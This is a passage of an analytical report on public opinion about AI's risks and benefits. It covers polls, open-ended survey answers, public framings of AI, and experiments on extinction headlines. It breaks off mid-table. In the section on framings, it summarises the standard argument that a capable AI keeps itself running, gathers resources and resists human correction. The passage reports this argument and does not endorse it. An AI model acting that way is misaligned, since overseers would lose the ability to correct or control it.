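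When *p* is 10%, racing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10. Slowing down is worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 35.5. The table shows how the best choice changes with *p*.

| *p* if companies race | Race | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 84.6 | 0 |
| 2% | 78 | 79.1 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | 35.5 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | −19 | 0 |

With these numbers, racing is best if *p* is below about 1.8%, slowing down is best from there to about 16.5%, and stopping is best above that. People with very different estimates of the danger, such as 3% and 15%, can therefore agree that AI should slow down, even if none of them thinks a catastrophe is likely.

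Slowing down is clearly better than both racing and stopping only if *B* and *L* are both large, as they are in the double-edged view. If *p* stays at 10%, someone who expects little good from AI and sets *B* at 10 gets −91 for racing and −41.5 for slowing down, and so should want to stop. An optimist who sets *B* at 100 but thinks the worst outcome would be a modest setback, with *L* at 10, gets 89 for racing and 85 for slowing down, and so should want to race.

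### How supporters of speed would disagree

The result depends most on the assumption that slowing down halves the risk. If slowing down cut *p* only from 10% to 9%, it would be worth −8.1, worse than stopping and barely better than racing. If it didn't reduce *p* at all, it would be worth −19, worse than racing, because people would wait longer for the benefits and face the same danger.

Supporters of speed have reason to doubt the halving because American companies are not the only ones building AI. If those companies slowed down and a less careful rival took the lead, the risk might rise. At a *p* of 12%, slowing down would be worth about −41. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that Trump has described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and that Joe Biden also wanted to keep the technology away from adversaries such as China. In its June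 survey, 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

This argument hasn't persuaded most voters. When Change Research made them choose in April, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. These voters may care less about leadership, or may not have considered that a rival's AI could endanger them too. A slowdown that China joined would avoid the problem, but the polls that mention China don't include that option.

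Extra time also reduces the risk only if companies use it well. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those people might expect a slowdown run by the companies to hardly lower *p*, which could be why even more people support independent safety standards than slowing down.

The loss from delay is also open to dispute. If slowing down lost half of the benefit, it would be worth −2.5 at a *p* of 10%, slightly worse than stopping. A patient with a fatal disease could reasonably think the loss is even greater, since a cure that comes five years late may be worth nothing to them. Supporters of speed can also object to valuing a permanent stop at 0, because a world without advanced AI would still have pandemics, wars and ageing, all of which AI might have helped with. If stopping were worth −20, even racing at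 a 10% risk would be better.

However, the 30% who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll wanted to stop only until safety can be evaluated, which is closer to a drastic slowdown. Suppose this pause would reduce the benefit by 30% but cut *p* from 10% to 2%. It would then be worth 48.6, more than the 35.5 for slowing down. So two people who agree about how much good and harm AI could do might still give Quinnipiac different answers, because one has more faith in safety testing.

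The ratio of *L* to *B* matters too. Optimists may think advanced AI would improve the world so much that missing out on it would be about as bad as losing the present world. With *L* at 100, the same as *B*, and *p* at 10%, racing scores 80 and slowing down scores 80.5. People who count all the future generations that extinction would prevent may put *L* far higher. With *L* at 10,000, slowing down beats racing once *p* passes about 0.2%, and stopping beats both above about 1.8%.

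Finally, many supporters of speed would say that *p* is close to zero. For anyone who agrees with Andreessen that it is exactly zero, racing is the better choice whatever the other numbers are. Some of the public are sceptical too. In Politico's poll, 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing, while about half thought the leaders meant them. But doubt about the danger can't explain all the support for continued development, because 31% in that poll favoured it and only 22% saw a very small risk or none. At least 9% therefore wanted to continue even though they saw a larger risk or were unsure how large it was.

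## Hopes and fears in people's own words

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans to rate AI's risks and benefits for society and to give, in their own words, the main reason for a high or low rating. A random half of the sample explained their risk ratings, and the other half explained their benefit ratings.

### What Americans told Pew

| Reason for rating the risks high (1,515 people) | Share | Reason for rating the benefits high (687 people) | Share |
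|---|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | AI makes people more efficient | 41% |
| AI makes information less accurate | 18% | AI expands human and technological abilities | 23% |
| Humans may not control AI | 17% | AI benefits society in general | 7% |
| People will use AI for bad purposes | 11% | AI brings economic benefits | 3% |
| AI takes jobs | 9% | AI helps people in need | 3% |

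Most of these reasons concern everyday life. Of the 27% in the largest risk category, 22% wrote that AI makes people lazy, dependent or less able to think. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a teacher in her forties who feared that AI was slowly taking over children's curiosity and critical thinking. By contrast, a man in his thirties was glad to hand over mundane tasks to AI because that saved time, which nobody can get back.

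People mentioned catastrophes and medical cures much less often. The 17% who worried about control include 9% who wrote about AI taking over and 8% who wrote that there is no control over it. One man in this category expected society to be too slow to regulate AI, which is more a fear about governments than about machines rebelling. The 23% who cited expanded abilities include 13% who cited health, medicine and research. Among all adults, 57% rated the risks high and 25% rated the benefits high, so only about 5% of all adults would have explained a high risk rating by an AI takeover, and about 3% would have explained a high benefit rating by medicine or science.

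People seem to draw much of their imagery of an AI takeover from films. Yam told 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the answers referred to *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### How answers become percentages

To get such figures, researchers code the answers. They read a batch, draw up a list of categories, assign each answer to one or more of them, and count the answers in each category. Two teams coding the same answers can get different percentages.

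*Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), by the online polling company Civiqs, put each of its 4,565 answers into one category, based on the concern the person expressed most strongly, whereas Pew Research Center let an answer count in several. An AI program helped sort the answers, and staff reviewed the sorting. The most common concern was false information and mistakes (21%), followed by malicious use (14%), lack of control and regulation (12%), dependence (11%), jobs (9%), deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of real people (8%), and AI becoming autonomous (8%).

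Some of the apparent disagreement between the two surveys about what Americans fear most comes from how they categorized answers. A man in his forties told Pew that criminals could use AI to fake people's faces and voices. Pew's report uses his answer as an example of malicious use, but it would have fit just as well in Civiqs's separate category for deepfakes. When combined, Civiqs's categories for lack of control and autonomous AI make up 20% of its answers, close to Pew's 17% for control.

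The questions differed too. Civiqs asked in what ways AI is "unsafe", and someone who thinks AI makes students lazy may not consider that a safety problem. This could explain why dependence ranked first in Pew's results but fourth in Civiqs's. Civiqs also left out the few people who thought AI was safe or were unsure, so its percentages describe people who named a danger, not all Americans.

### The public and the people who shape AI

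For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, 330 participants recruited through the opt-in site Prolific each filled in a black card for fears and a white one for hopes, and rated the strength of each from 0 to 10. Software grouped similar sentences, and two researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

| Fear | Mentions | Hope | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 144 | Better services, such as medicine | 74 |
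| Irresponsible use | 66 | Handling repetitive tasks | 65 |
| Misinformation | 55 | Access to information | 50 |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | 49 | Innovation, such as research | 40 |
| Less inventive thinking | 42 | More jobs | 22 |

Fears about jobs were by far the most common on the cards, but only 9% of Pew's respondents gave jobs as a reason for high risk. Pew asked for one main reason and about society as a whole, whereas people could write any fear on the cards. They had to write at least 70 characters, which left room for a second or third worry.

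Across all the published themes, participants mentioned fears 493 times and hopes 284 times. Yet they rated their hope slightly higher than their fear, by 0.8 points on average. A long list of worries is therefore poor evidence of pessimism, since people may find it easier to describe what could go wrong. Many of the hopes were also vague, such as "doing positive things for mankind", which makes them hard to sort into themes.

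The 0.8 average, like an overall verdict, can't show how many people had both strong hopes and strong fears. The research team has released its data, which could be used to count them.

The study compared these participants with 100 "AI influencers", the people *Time* magazine named in 2023 as the most influential in AI. The influencers' hopes and fears came from their interviews with the magazine. Like the participants, the influencers mentioned jobs most often (13 times), followed by privacy (12), irresponsible use (11), innovation (10) and global conflict (8). The public expressed 86 distinct fears and 75 distinct hopes, while the influencers expressed 56 fears and 71 hopes.

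*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* concludes that the public worries about losing control of AI while influencers stress regulation, "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money. The evidence doesn't support that claim about motives. Only 31% of the influencers worked in industry. Nobody asked them to fill in a card, and people interviewed about their achievements will naturally talk about what they hope their work will do.

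Participants also chose between pairs of aims taken from the influencers' interviews. For each pair, they imagined looking back in ten years and picked the aim they would wish money had gone to. Of the 40 aims, using AI for scientific breakthroughs ranked second and preventing AI from destroying humanity ranked sixth, so participants as a group gave high priority to both sides of the double-edged view once they saw it. But preventing the use of AI to develop new pathogens ranked only 34th, although an engineered pandemic is one of the more obvious ways AI could help destroy humanity. Participants seem to have responded to how large an outcome sounded without thinking much about how it might happen.

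### What people leave out

When people write about AI in their own words, the share who mention a worry understates the share who have it. If everyone had the same five worries and wrote down one at random, each worry would come out at about 20%. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses short instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an AI model. It treats them as "top of mind" preferences that depend on recent news and on what people happen to remember.

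Pollsters have found on other topics that people choose an answer more often when the question lists it. After the 2008 US presidential election, 35% of voters named the economy when asked which issue had mattered most to them, but 58% chose it when it was one of five options, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. The gap looks larger for AI. In late 2025, YouGov showed 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms for a survey by Anthropic (2026) and counted everyone who was at least somewhat worried about each.

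| Concern | Pew Research Center, own words | Civiqs, own words | Anthropic, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 9% | 9% | 64% |
| Dependence on AI | 22% | 11% | 56% |
| False information | 18% | 21% | 52% |

The last column probably overstates serious concern, because being "somewhat worried" takes little conviction. But Pew found a similar gap with a stricter measure. In the same survey as the open question, 51% of all adults were extremely or very concerned that using AI would make people worse at doing things on their own.

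The hopes people report also depend on how they are asked. In their own words, people who saw high benefits mostly wrote about efficiency. When Anthropic's survey asked people to pick their top three hopes from a list of 17, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer, the most popular option, and 23% chose making life easier in general. Evidently, many people want AI to cure cancer but don't think of it first when asked what AI is good for.

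What people leave out is even clearer in the answers of those who told Pew why they saw high benefits. Only 2% of them wrote that AI has both benefits and risks, although 60% of all those who rated the benefits high also rated the risks high. Those who explained their rating were answering a question about benefits. The same caution applies to extinction. The 9% who wrote about AI taking over are those who thought of it first, and presumably many more would agree that it could happen.

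Between 16% and 22% of the people Pew Research Center asked to explain their AI ratings gave no answer. Open questions get fewer replies partly because typing an answer takes more effort than ticking a box, according to Pew's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*.

Earlier questions can also influence what people write. *Writing Survey Questions* warns that people are much more likely to mention an idea if a previous question raised it. In Pew's published list of questions, the question about people getting worse at doing things on their own comes just before the ratings and the request for reasons. Some of the 27% who wrote about the erosion of human abilities may have been repeating an idea they had just read, so that reason's lead over the others is less secure than it looks.

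People don't necessarily reveal more when asked face to face. In British focus groups for *Assessment of Public Anxieties About AI* (2024), 86% of participants said they had no significant concerns. Then 53 interviews and an anonymous survey of 867 people found deep anxiety about jobs, privacy and how AI is governed. Focus group participants may not have wanted to look fearful in front of strangers, though the survey and interviews may also have prompted worries that the groups did not.

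### The same property as gain and loss

In Pew's results, the leading benefit of AI is that it saves effort, and the leading risk is that relying on it weakens people's skills. Some respondents didn't count saved effort as a benefit. Of those who rated AI's benefits low, 27% said AI makes people dependent or lazy. But Pew had each person explain only one rating, so its results can't show whether the same people see AI as both a help and a threat to their skills.

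For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had a version of Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and concerns in December 2025. An Israeli lawyer saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. Anthropic also used Claude to code the interviews, and found five such pairs of benefit and harm. The table shows how many people raised each one and how many had experienced or observed it themselves.

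| Benefit | Raised it | Had seen it | Related harm | Raised it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Losing the ability to think | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | Time savings that prove illusory | 18% | 17% |
| Economic gains | 28% | 19% | Losing work or income | 18% | 4% |

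People who mentioned a benefit were more likely than others to mention the matching harm, whereas the affect heuristic would predict that they would be less likely to. For example, those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it.

Some of this pattern could arise because talkative people mention more of everything. The interviewer also asked about hopes first and then about developments that would go against them, which encourages people to pair the two. Anthropic replies that the interview's structure should have affected all five pairs about equally, but the link was much weaker for economic gains and losses than for emotional support. That is a fair point, but it is still unclear how much of the weaker links is real. The participants were also active users of Anthropic's product, so they had probably found it useful.

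Even if the pattern is real, it shows mixed feelings about AI's place in people's own lives. A person can enjoy a chatbot's company and worry about needing it too much without expecting AI to transform or destroy the world. Only 9.4% of these users said their main hope was for AI to solve problems such as disease and poverty, and 6.7% raised existential risk.

### Benefits at hand, harms at a distance

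Most of the benefits people describe are ones they have experienced, while many of the harms are ones they expect to happen to society. In the interviews, nine in ten of those who talked about learning had seen the benefit first-hand, but fewer than a quarter of those who talked about losing work had experienced it. The main exceptions among the harms are unreliable answers and illusory time savings, which most of those who complained about them had experienced. Whether people have experienced an effect therefore depends less on whether it is good or bad than on whether it concerns one person's day or a whole economy.

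The wording of the questions partly explains these answers. Anthropic's interviewer asked users what AI would do "for you" if they could wave a magic wand, which invites a personal answer. Pew's result is better evidence because Pew asked about benefits for society, and people still wrote mostly about efficiency.

People who fear dependence on AI also seem to worry mostly about the future or about other people. In Anthropic's survey of the public, only about a fifth of those worried about dependence said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried.

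People can check for themselves whether a chatbot saves them time, but they have to rely on news, films and other people's arguments to judge whether AI will cause mass unemployment in 2040. Their long-run expectations are therefore probably easier to change, in either direction, than their opinions of the tools they use.

### Blaming the people in charge

Many of the fears are about people. One respondent told Civiqs that AI wasn't frightening, but "capitalists who want to replace workers with it" were. Another called the technology benign and blamed humans with bad intentions. Others complained that companies were chasing profit too fast to make AI safe, or asked who was monitoring the programmers.

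British discussions have produced similar complaints. In 2024, ai@cam, a University of Cambridge programme, held workshops with 40 members of the public in Liverpool and Cambridge. Participants wanted laws to limit technology companies' influence over public services because they worried that profit might come before quality. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire quoted in Diffusion's *UK Compass*, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

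Sorting written answers into categories can hide how common such distrust is. Someone who writes that AI will take jobs may be thinking of the employer who makes the cuts, but the answer goes under "job loss". Only 2% of Pew's respondents who saw high risks gave a general distrust of technology companies as a reason, but in Anthropic's survey just 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI.

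People who blame those in charge may also support AI under certain conditions, so such blame, like the fear of misuse, is easy to combine with the double-edged view. NDORMS, a medical research department at the University of Oxford, held focus groups with members of the British public. Their support for sharing health data with AI researchers depended on clear public benefit, strong safeguards and meaningful consent.

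## The framings used in public argument about AI

People arguing in public about AI's long-run effects often compare it to something familiar, such as a bomb, a race or a microwave oven, and each comparison makes some conclusions easier to reach. Some of these framings encourage the view that AI could bring both harm and benefit, and others discourage it.

### Promise and peril together

In June 2015, while he was co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Lovely, 2024) collects many such remarks by technology executives. Anyone who believes both parts of this message holds the double-edged view.

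Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains why almost every version of AI companies' message sounds suspicious. When companies promise that AI will transform people's lives, many people think of a chatbot that helps with emails and wonder why that is so important. When companies warn that AI could become vastly more powerful, people naturally ask why they are racing to build it. Those who distrust both the promises and the warnings may decide that AI is mostly hype.

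Dario Amodei has admitted that talking about AI's benefits no longer persuades people. In remarks from August 2026 quoted by Willison (2026), he called the promise to cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and said most people thought it deceptive. He said that actually curing cancer would win back trust.

### The extinction statement of 2023

The best-known comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics is a signed, one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It calls for making it "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" to reduce the danger that AI wipes out humanity, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples of such risks.

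Hundreds of people signed the statement on AI extinction risk. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, but no leader of Meta did.

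Two months earlier, Elon Musk and others had called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Altman had criticised their letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The new statement didn't mention a pause, and it left out how likely extinction was, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it, so people who disagreed about all three could sign.

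The organisers openly wanted to change what people felt able to say. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives one aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the LessWrong post announcing it, describes a hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas considered respectable. The one sentence that signatories endorsed contains no argument, so its force depends on who signed it.

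An audience could infer from the comparison of AI to nuclear war and pandemics that AI might do vast harm and that governments can reduce the danger. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that countries had already cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. But nuclear war and pandemics have no benefits, so the comparison conveys only AI's dangers. A comparison to nuclear power would have conveyed both dangers and benefits.

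Pollsters later turned the sentence into a survey question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of three groups. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the sentence. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. In March 2026, 93% agreed among 89 people who had come to hear Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue at Harvard that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

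The last group was self-selected, but the gap between voters and students is harder to explain. The word "alongside" is ambiguous, so perhaps many voters heard a proposal to reduce a danger, which is easy to support, while more of the students heard a claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war.

Agreement is also a poor guide to a person's p(doom). Before the Harvard talk, 43% of that audience put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe below 40%, so at least 36% of the audience must have both given an estimate that low and agreed with the statement.

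### A race, or a machine that escapes

Lovely reports that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told an audience at Harvard in November 2024 that a lead of even a few months over China could bring "a very, very profound advantage". People who accept this will infer that AI is extremely powerful and that the danger depends on who gets it first, so any delay will look reckless to them.

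The image of a race can also support the opposite conclusion, that nobody should want to win. In September 2026, Senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of being in a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios. Senator Ted Cruz, one of the loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" the same week, so one person can hold both views.

Talk of an AI race may also help to create one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that society's response to AI will depend partly on how people interpret it, and gives the example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. In the same way, if American companies speed up because they believe China is racing, they give China a reason to race.

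In another framing, the danger is the machine itself. OpenAI has written that it doesn't "have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual argument step by step:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want from an AI, just as King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat.
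2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve by staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping the goal unchanged, so the AI has a reason to do all three.
3. An AI that can improve its own intelligence may get better and better at doing so, and soon far exceed human ability.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist, and it will be clever enough to succeed.

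Someone who accepts every step of this argument will infer that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, and that its makers' good intentions offer little protection. Whether they also expect great benefits depends on whether they think people can solve the problem in the first step before AI reaches the third.

### An ordinary technology, and harms that already exist

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". The computer scientist Newport gave a version of this framing in *Dear AI Companies* in June 2026. He wants AI companies to "act like normal consumer product companies" by explaining what their tools are good for and justifying the costs.

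In this framing, AI's benefits and harms are both limited, and the usual rules for products can deal with the harms. It may be persuasive because it fits most people's experience of chatbots. It is hard to reconcile with the double-edged view, in which AI's benefits and harms are both large.

Other critics say present harms matter more than imagined ones. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" to distract people from "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She also called their claims of power unsubstantiated.

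People who agree with her will probably like AI less and think it is less powerful. In the power-and-liking model, both changes reduce the benefits they expect, while the risk they see could rise or fall. So this framing, though highly critical of AI, discourages the double-edged view.

### Four hopes and four fears

Hopeful and frightening stories about AI often describe much the same future. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked 1,078 members of a British online panel about four hopes for AI, each paired with a fear. Respondents saw all eight in random order, without labels marking them as good or bad, and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

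| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: revolutionise medicine so that we live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Fear: make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Hope: make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Fear: replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Hope: become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
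| Fear: make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Hope: strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Fear: let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Two of the four hopes, the perfect friend and smarter weapons, worried more people than they excited. Cave and colleagues suggest that many people recognise the scenario behind each pair and respond to it according to their predispositions, "regardless of how it is framed".

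The figures only partly support this. An easier life and the replacement of humans both involve machines taking over human tasks, yet 13% were concerned about the first and 51% about the second. The second description also mentioned relationships, which Cave and colleagues say was an oversight, so some of the extra concern may have been about loneliness. The survey also put concern and excitement at opposite ends of one scale, so its results cannot distinguish people who felt both from people who felt neither. This affects the result for living forever, where 54% were neither clearly excited nor clearly concerned.

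Public stories about AI may separate hope from fear more sharply than people do. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about the stories they thought dominated. The positive ones were overly optimistic or made AI seem magical, and the negative ones involved a spectacular takeover or a threat to people's livelihoods and safety. All 25 found this polarisation unhelpful. They wanted more stories about what people want from AI in everyday life, but such stories attract less attention. One social scientist wanted people to remember that the technology which detects movement in drone footage also helps to read hospital scans.

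The study records what scholars believed the stories were but does not compare those beliefs with the stories themselves. It also predates ChatGPT, and AI company leaders have since told the public both kinds of story at once.

### Breaking arguments into premises

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines why people who know a lot about AI reach such different conclusions. The researchers used AI models to break down what guests said in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series that has featured many leading figures in AI.

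The models first summarised each guest's statements about AI's effects. Two models then separately identified the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third model decided the final version and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. Three symbols link the premises into a chain: "+" joins those that work together, "⇒" points to what follows from them, and "^" attaches a value judgment to a claim. Finally, the models paired every optimistic chain on a topic with every pessimistic one, checked whether one person could hold both conclusions, and identified the premises that conflicted.

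Part of an argument by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shows how this works. LeCun concludes that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks, which gradual development and countermeasures can manage. One of three routes to this conclusion has four premises:

| | Premise | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A | An AI that tries to manipulate someone will have to deal with that person's AI assistant, which will be at least as smart | Forecast |
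| B | The assistant will block such attacks, as a spam filter does | Causal |
| C | Throughout history, breakthroughs have led to countermeasures | Fact |
| D | AI breakthroughs will spread quickly, so nobody will gain a lasting advantage | Causal |

In symbols, the argument is (A + B) + (C + D) ⇒ the risks are manageable. A and B depend on each other. If attackers had much smarter AI than their victims, A would be false and the filter in B might not work.

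Yampolskiy reaches the opposite conclusion, that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superhuman AI. One of his premises is that existential risks allow no second chance. This conflicts with LeCun's use of C, because a countermeasure invented after the first disaster is useless if that disaster kills everyone. Neither man thinks extinction would be acceptable, but they also disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Koçak and colleagues call this a root disagreement because settling it would remove four others that depend on it.

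The same pattern holds across the debate on existential risk, where causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, facts 19% and values 11%. In the debate on jobs, forecasts alone made up 48%. So guests mostly agreed about what would be good or bad but disagreed about what would happen and why.

The method also shows how often hopeful and fearful conclusions are compatible. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other, compared with only 37% on jobs, where AI could, for example, make society both richer and more unequal. Some guests argued both ways about extinction, and the models discarded 40 pairs because both chains came from the same person.

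Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation. But the models worked from summaries, and many of the premises they supplied were guesses about what a guest meant. The guests are also mostly experts or entrepreneurs, and members of the public may disagree about AI for other reasons, such as distrust of the people in charge.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think company leaders warn about AI's dangers because the warnings make the technology seem powerful. The journalist Brian Merchant wrote in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power helps an executive like Altman market it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*.

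Some of the companies' material looks like advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) traces one widely repeated story about GPT-4 to OpenAI's system card, a document about a model's training and failures. The card left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce the frightening behaviour.

Newport argues that the warnings are indefensible whether or not they are sincere, because company leaders who believe them should stop building AI and try to stop everyone else, and those who don't are frightening millions of people for money. But leaders might also be sincerely afraid and expect a less careful rival to build the technology anyway. David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave roughly this description of them to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). Krueger conceded that they may sometimes exaggerate to promote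 their products, but called the claim that warnings of extinction are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because researchers had worried about extinction for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Lovely finds that most of the largest technology companies play down fear of AI, which is evidence against the claim that fear helps sell it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped" in 2018. In February 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he became more optimistic as the company grew. *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their…*, a post on LessWrong, adds that some people have made sacrifices to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, was prepared to give up millions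 of dollars in shares.

Different incentives weaken the comparison with large companies. Meta and Amazon already had profitable businesses that new regulation could hurt, whereas a young company needs investors and recruits to believe that it is making history. One commenter on Lovely's post thought Altman's record fitted this exactly, because he gave warnings while they attracted support and reassurance once they didn't. Lovely largely agreed that some people may have exploited the fear, but guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015.

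Even a sincere warning about AI can work as advertising. In the power-and-liking model, it makes AI seem more powerful and less likeable, and investors may care mainly about the power. Among the general public, this advertising has apparently backfired. Axios reports that AI companies are worried about how much the public dislikes AI, and Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes the companies' leaders as baffled that people believed them.

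### Does fiction cause the fear?

*The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, says that scenarios of AI taking over rest "less on science than science fiction". Some people do associate AI with films, and mentioned *Terminator* in their open answers to Pew. In the British survey, a quarter of the people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, which is how films usually portray it.

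Yet only 14 of those 622 people mentioned fiction. They were asked what AI is, not why anyone feared it, so fiction could still have influenced people who had forgotten it or didn't think to mention it. Stronger evidence against such an influence is that only 39% of people with less education and income had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, compared with 47% of better-educated and richer people. Cave and colleagues had expected the opposite, because British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with pictures from *Terminator*.

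Films may give people an image for a fear they have for other reasons. The argument about King Midas and self-improving machines also doesn't depend on how films portray robots. To show that fiction causes fear, researchers would need to compare people who had seen such films with similar people who hadn't.

### Does extinction talk crowd out present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with today's risks. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument behind such appeals. Talk of extinction supposedly distracts from the harm AI is already doing by attracting hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turning the attention of companies and politicians to the future.

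Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the claim about investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and could also have caused the talk of extinction. They add that executives were only some of the people who signed the 2023 statement. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, but these points don't depend on trusting a campaign group.)

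Warnings about extinction don't seem to have crowded other concerns out of public argument, either. More than three years after the statement, Axios wrote that much of the backlash against AI had so far centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. But present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings, so researchers have tested the distraction claim with experiments.

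In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in ten million, as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk of extinction from AI.

Price's principle is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it is not enough to decide how to divide limited money and attention. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and some present harms could well be worse than that. A 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Critics who say present harms matter more therefore need to argue that extinction is very unlikely, or that nobody can do much about it yet.

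## Experiments that show people headlines and arguments

Researchers can test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms by showing some people headlines about extinction, showing others none, and then asking everyone about both kinds of danger. If the groups are chosen at random, they should start out alike, so any sizeable difference afterwards probably comes from the headlines. Polls can't isolate the headlines' effect, because people who follow news about extinction may have differed from everyone else before they read it.

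### Extinction headlines and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific in 2024. The experiments tested 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

In each experiment, three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style.

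In the February experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The May experiment split this into two ratings, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be if they happened. In June, participants rated all three. The table shows how ratings differed between people who had read extinction headlines and people who had read nothing.

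| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | P | Adjusted P |
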